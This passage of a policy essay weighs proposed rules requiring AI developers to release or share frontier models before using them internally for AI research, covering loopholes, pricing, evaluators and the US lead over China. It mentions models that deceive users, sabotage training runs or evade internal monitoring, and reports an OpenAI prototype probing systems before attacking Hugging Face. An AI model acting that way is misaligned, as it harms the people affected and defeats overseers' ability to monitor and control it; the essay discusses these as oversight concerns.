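| Leaders using exclusive abilities to gain power | Less | Yes |

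The sets only partly overlap, so the subset claim is false as Patel states it, but part of the argument holds. If a model can't be released because it deceives its users or ignores its instructions, that is also an excellent reason not to let it work on its successor. We learn much less about whether a model would sabotage a training run if it is withheld because it knows too much about viruses. The monitoring tasks also differ. Monitoring for misuse requires inferring a stranger's intentions from a few requests, while internal monitoring involves known users but may have to catch a model that is trying to evade it.

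AdamYedidia, who found Patel's essay mostly persuasive, restates its argument in terms of stakes. Releasing a powerful model is risky, but using it for recursive self-improvement is riskier, so a developer should take the smaller risk first. This version depends on the developer learning something from the smaller risk that makes the larger one safer, but not on one set of problems containing the other.

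AdamYedidia doubts, with good reason, that 90 days of public use without incident would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for self-improvement. Customers would use it behind classifiers and without access to the developer's training systems. Patel suggests that the public version might also refuse to do frontier AI research, in which case customers wouldn't test the work that makes the model dangerous internally. Public use is better at revealing ordinary faults, and a serious failure in those 90 days would be very informative. But if nothing went wrong, an embedded evaluator would still have to examine how the model behaved in research.

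A model too dangerous for the public should not be barred from all internal use, because its developer might need it to test the model's safeguards or repair the developer's own software. Patel's rule would mostly allow these uses, because it covers only building a successor. Brinton's rule covers internal research and development generally, so it would need an exception at least for safety tests.

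### Sharing internal models with rivals

Another proposal, internal model transparency, would require a developer that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at competing developers, though not necessarily to the public. The requirement is meant to weaken the motive for automating AI research, which is to have better research tools than everyone else.

Suppose a model that is good at AI research costs $10 billion to build, brings in $7 billion from sales, and gives its developer a lead over rivals worth another $6 billion. The developer gains $3 billion by building it. If rivals could use the model from the first day, the lead would be worth nothing and the developer would lose $3 billion. It would do better to wait for someone else to build one. Every other developer would have the same reason to wait, so progress could slow without a regulator having to decide which models are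 dangerous.

The result depends heavily on sales. If sales were worth $12 billion, the developer would build the model under either rule. Coding models earn a lot of money and are also useful for AI research, so a rule that removes only the lead may change little. It could speed up progress at first, because a developer two months behind would immediately get the leader's research tools. That would bring more companies close to the frontier and make a slowdown harder to negotiate.

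Rivals would also have a good opportunity to copy the model from its outputs, and each additional company with access would give thieves another target. But if Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety teams had had access to OpenAI's prototype, they might have noticed its habit of probing systems before it attacked Hugging Face. Independent investigators could also look for such behavior, with less reason to copy what they saw. If the aim is mainly to find dangers, the proposal to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access would work better. Customers would benefit from internal model transparency only indirectly, if it kept several developers close enough to compete.

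### Ways around an access rule

A developer could technically comply with any of the release rules while giving outsiders a much weaker version of the model. Anthropic diverted under 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions to an older model at launch, but another company might divert half and still call its product a public release. To guard against this, a regulator could allow restrictions only for dangers on a published list, limit how many ordinary requests the developer could divert, and have evaluators give the internal and public versions the same tests.

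Patel's exception for AI research could preserve the developer's advantage in building the next model. If customers' versions refuse frontier AI research, only the developer can use the model for that research after the 90 days, even though the public can see the model and use it for other work.

A developer could also keep outsiders away by charging a very high price. Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output at launch. At $5,000, almost nobody would use the model, but it would technically be on sale. Internal model transparency has the same problem, since a developer could charge its rivals so much that access was useless. The rule could count only days on which outsiders used the model at least a certain amount. It could instead limit the developer's profit margin, but officials would then have to understand the developer's costs. A developer with a real shortage of chips might be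 unable to serve many people. To meet a minimum, it would have to take chips from research, which would slow it down further.

A developer can change a model's label even more easily than its price. The labels on OpenAI's research prototype and Anthropic's exploratory Model 2 may well have been accurate. But if a rule exempted experiments, developers could call any internal model an experiment for as long as their researchers needed it. The rule would have to depend on what the model did rather than its label.

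Brinton's rule is harder to write into law than it sounds. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, so an unreleased model literally helps to improve itself. Developers also use small models to grade answers or filter data. If the rule covered all of these uses, it would forbid much ordinary training. It therefore needs exceptions, and a developer could try to fit its research agents into them. The rule might reasonably cover only models that design experiments or write research code for other models, but many systems would do some of that work alongside ordinary training tasks.

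The public can't tell whether a company follows these rules by looking at its products. Somebody would have to compare the weights of the public and internal models, examine the records of what researchers used, and trace what each model contributed to the next. Embedded evaluators could do this if they had the access Amodei describes. Brinton's and Patel's rules therefore need evaluators inside the company, even though the rules are meant to rely more on people outside it.

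### Competitors who keep going

If the waiting period applied only to models that advanced the frontier, a developer just behind the leader could use its new model at once, while the leader waited 60 to 90 days. That developer might then catch up, or pass the leader and have to wait itself. One company would be less likely to get far ahead, but more companies would be in a close race. If the rule instead covered all large developers and compared each new model with the same company's previous one, the leader's advantage would change less.

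Patel's rule has a similar gap. It forbids a developer to use a new model to build that model's successor. If the rule were read literally, OpenAI could use a newly released Claude to improve its own models while Anthropic waited out the 90 days. A restriction in the public version, like the one Anthropic put in Fable 5, would prevent most of this if it worked. Otherwise the law would have to forbid every developer to use the model for frontier research during that period.

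American law can't easily impose such a rule on Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He would also use export controls on chips to slow China down, and try to cooperate with it on safety. Brinton thinks a rule limited to released models would still let the United States stay ahead.

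Lifland thinks the American lead is far too short, because making superintelligence safe with high confidence would probably take many years of slower progress. On this view, the United States should pause AI research soon and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, American developers should go no faster than they needed to stay ahead. The dispute is mostly about how hard it will be to make the models safe. A domestic waiting period would be very valuable if a few more months of testing were enough, but no American lead could cover a delay of ten years.

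Even the modest proposal would use up much of the US lead if China didn't slow down too. One estimate in July 2026 put the lead at about eight months. Lifland expects a delay of three and a half to five months for AI office work, which is roughly two-fifths to three-fifths of that. Patel's rule could use up more of the lead, because a developer has to prepare a model for release before the 90 days begin. It would also put the model within reach of Chinese developers while American developers couldn't use it for this research. To prevent this, Patel suggests that the public version refuse such work, but rivals could still try to copy the model through its outputs.

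An agreement with China would remove much of this drawback if both sides could verify it. Anyone could easily check that a Chinese developer had put a model on sale by trying it. But to find out whether the developer's researchers were using a better one, inspectors would need the kind of access inside the company that American developers were only beginning to give their own evaluators.
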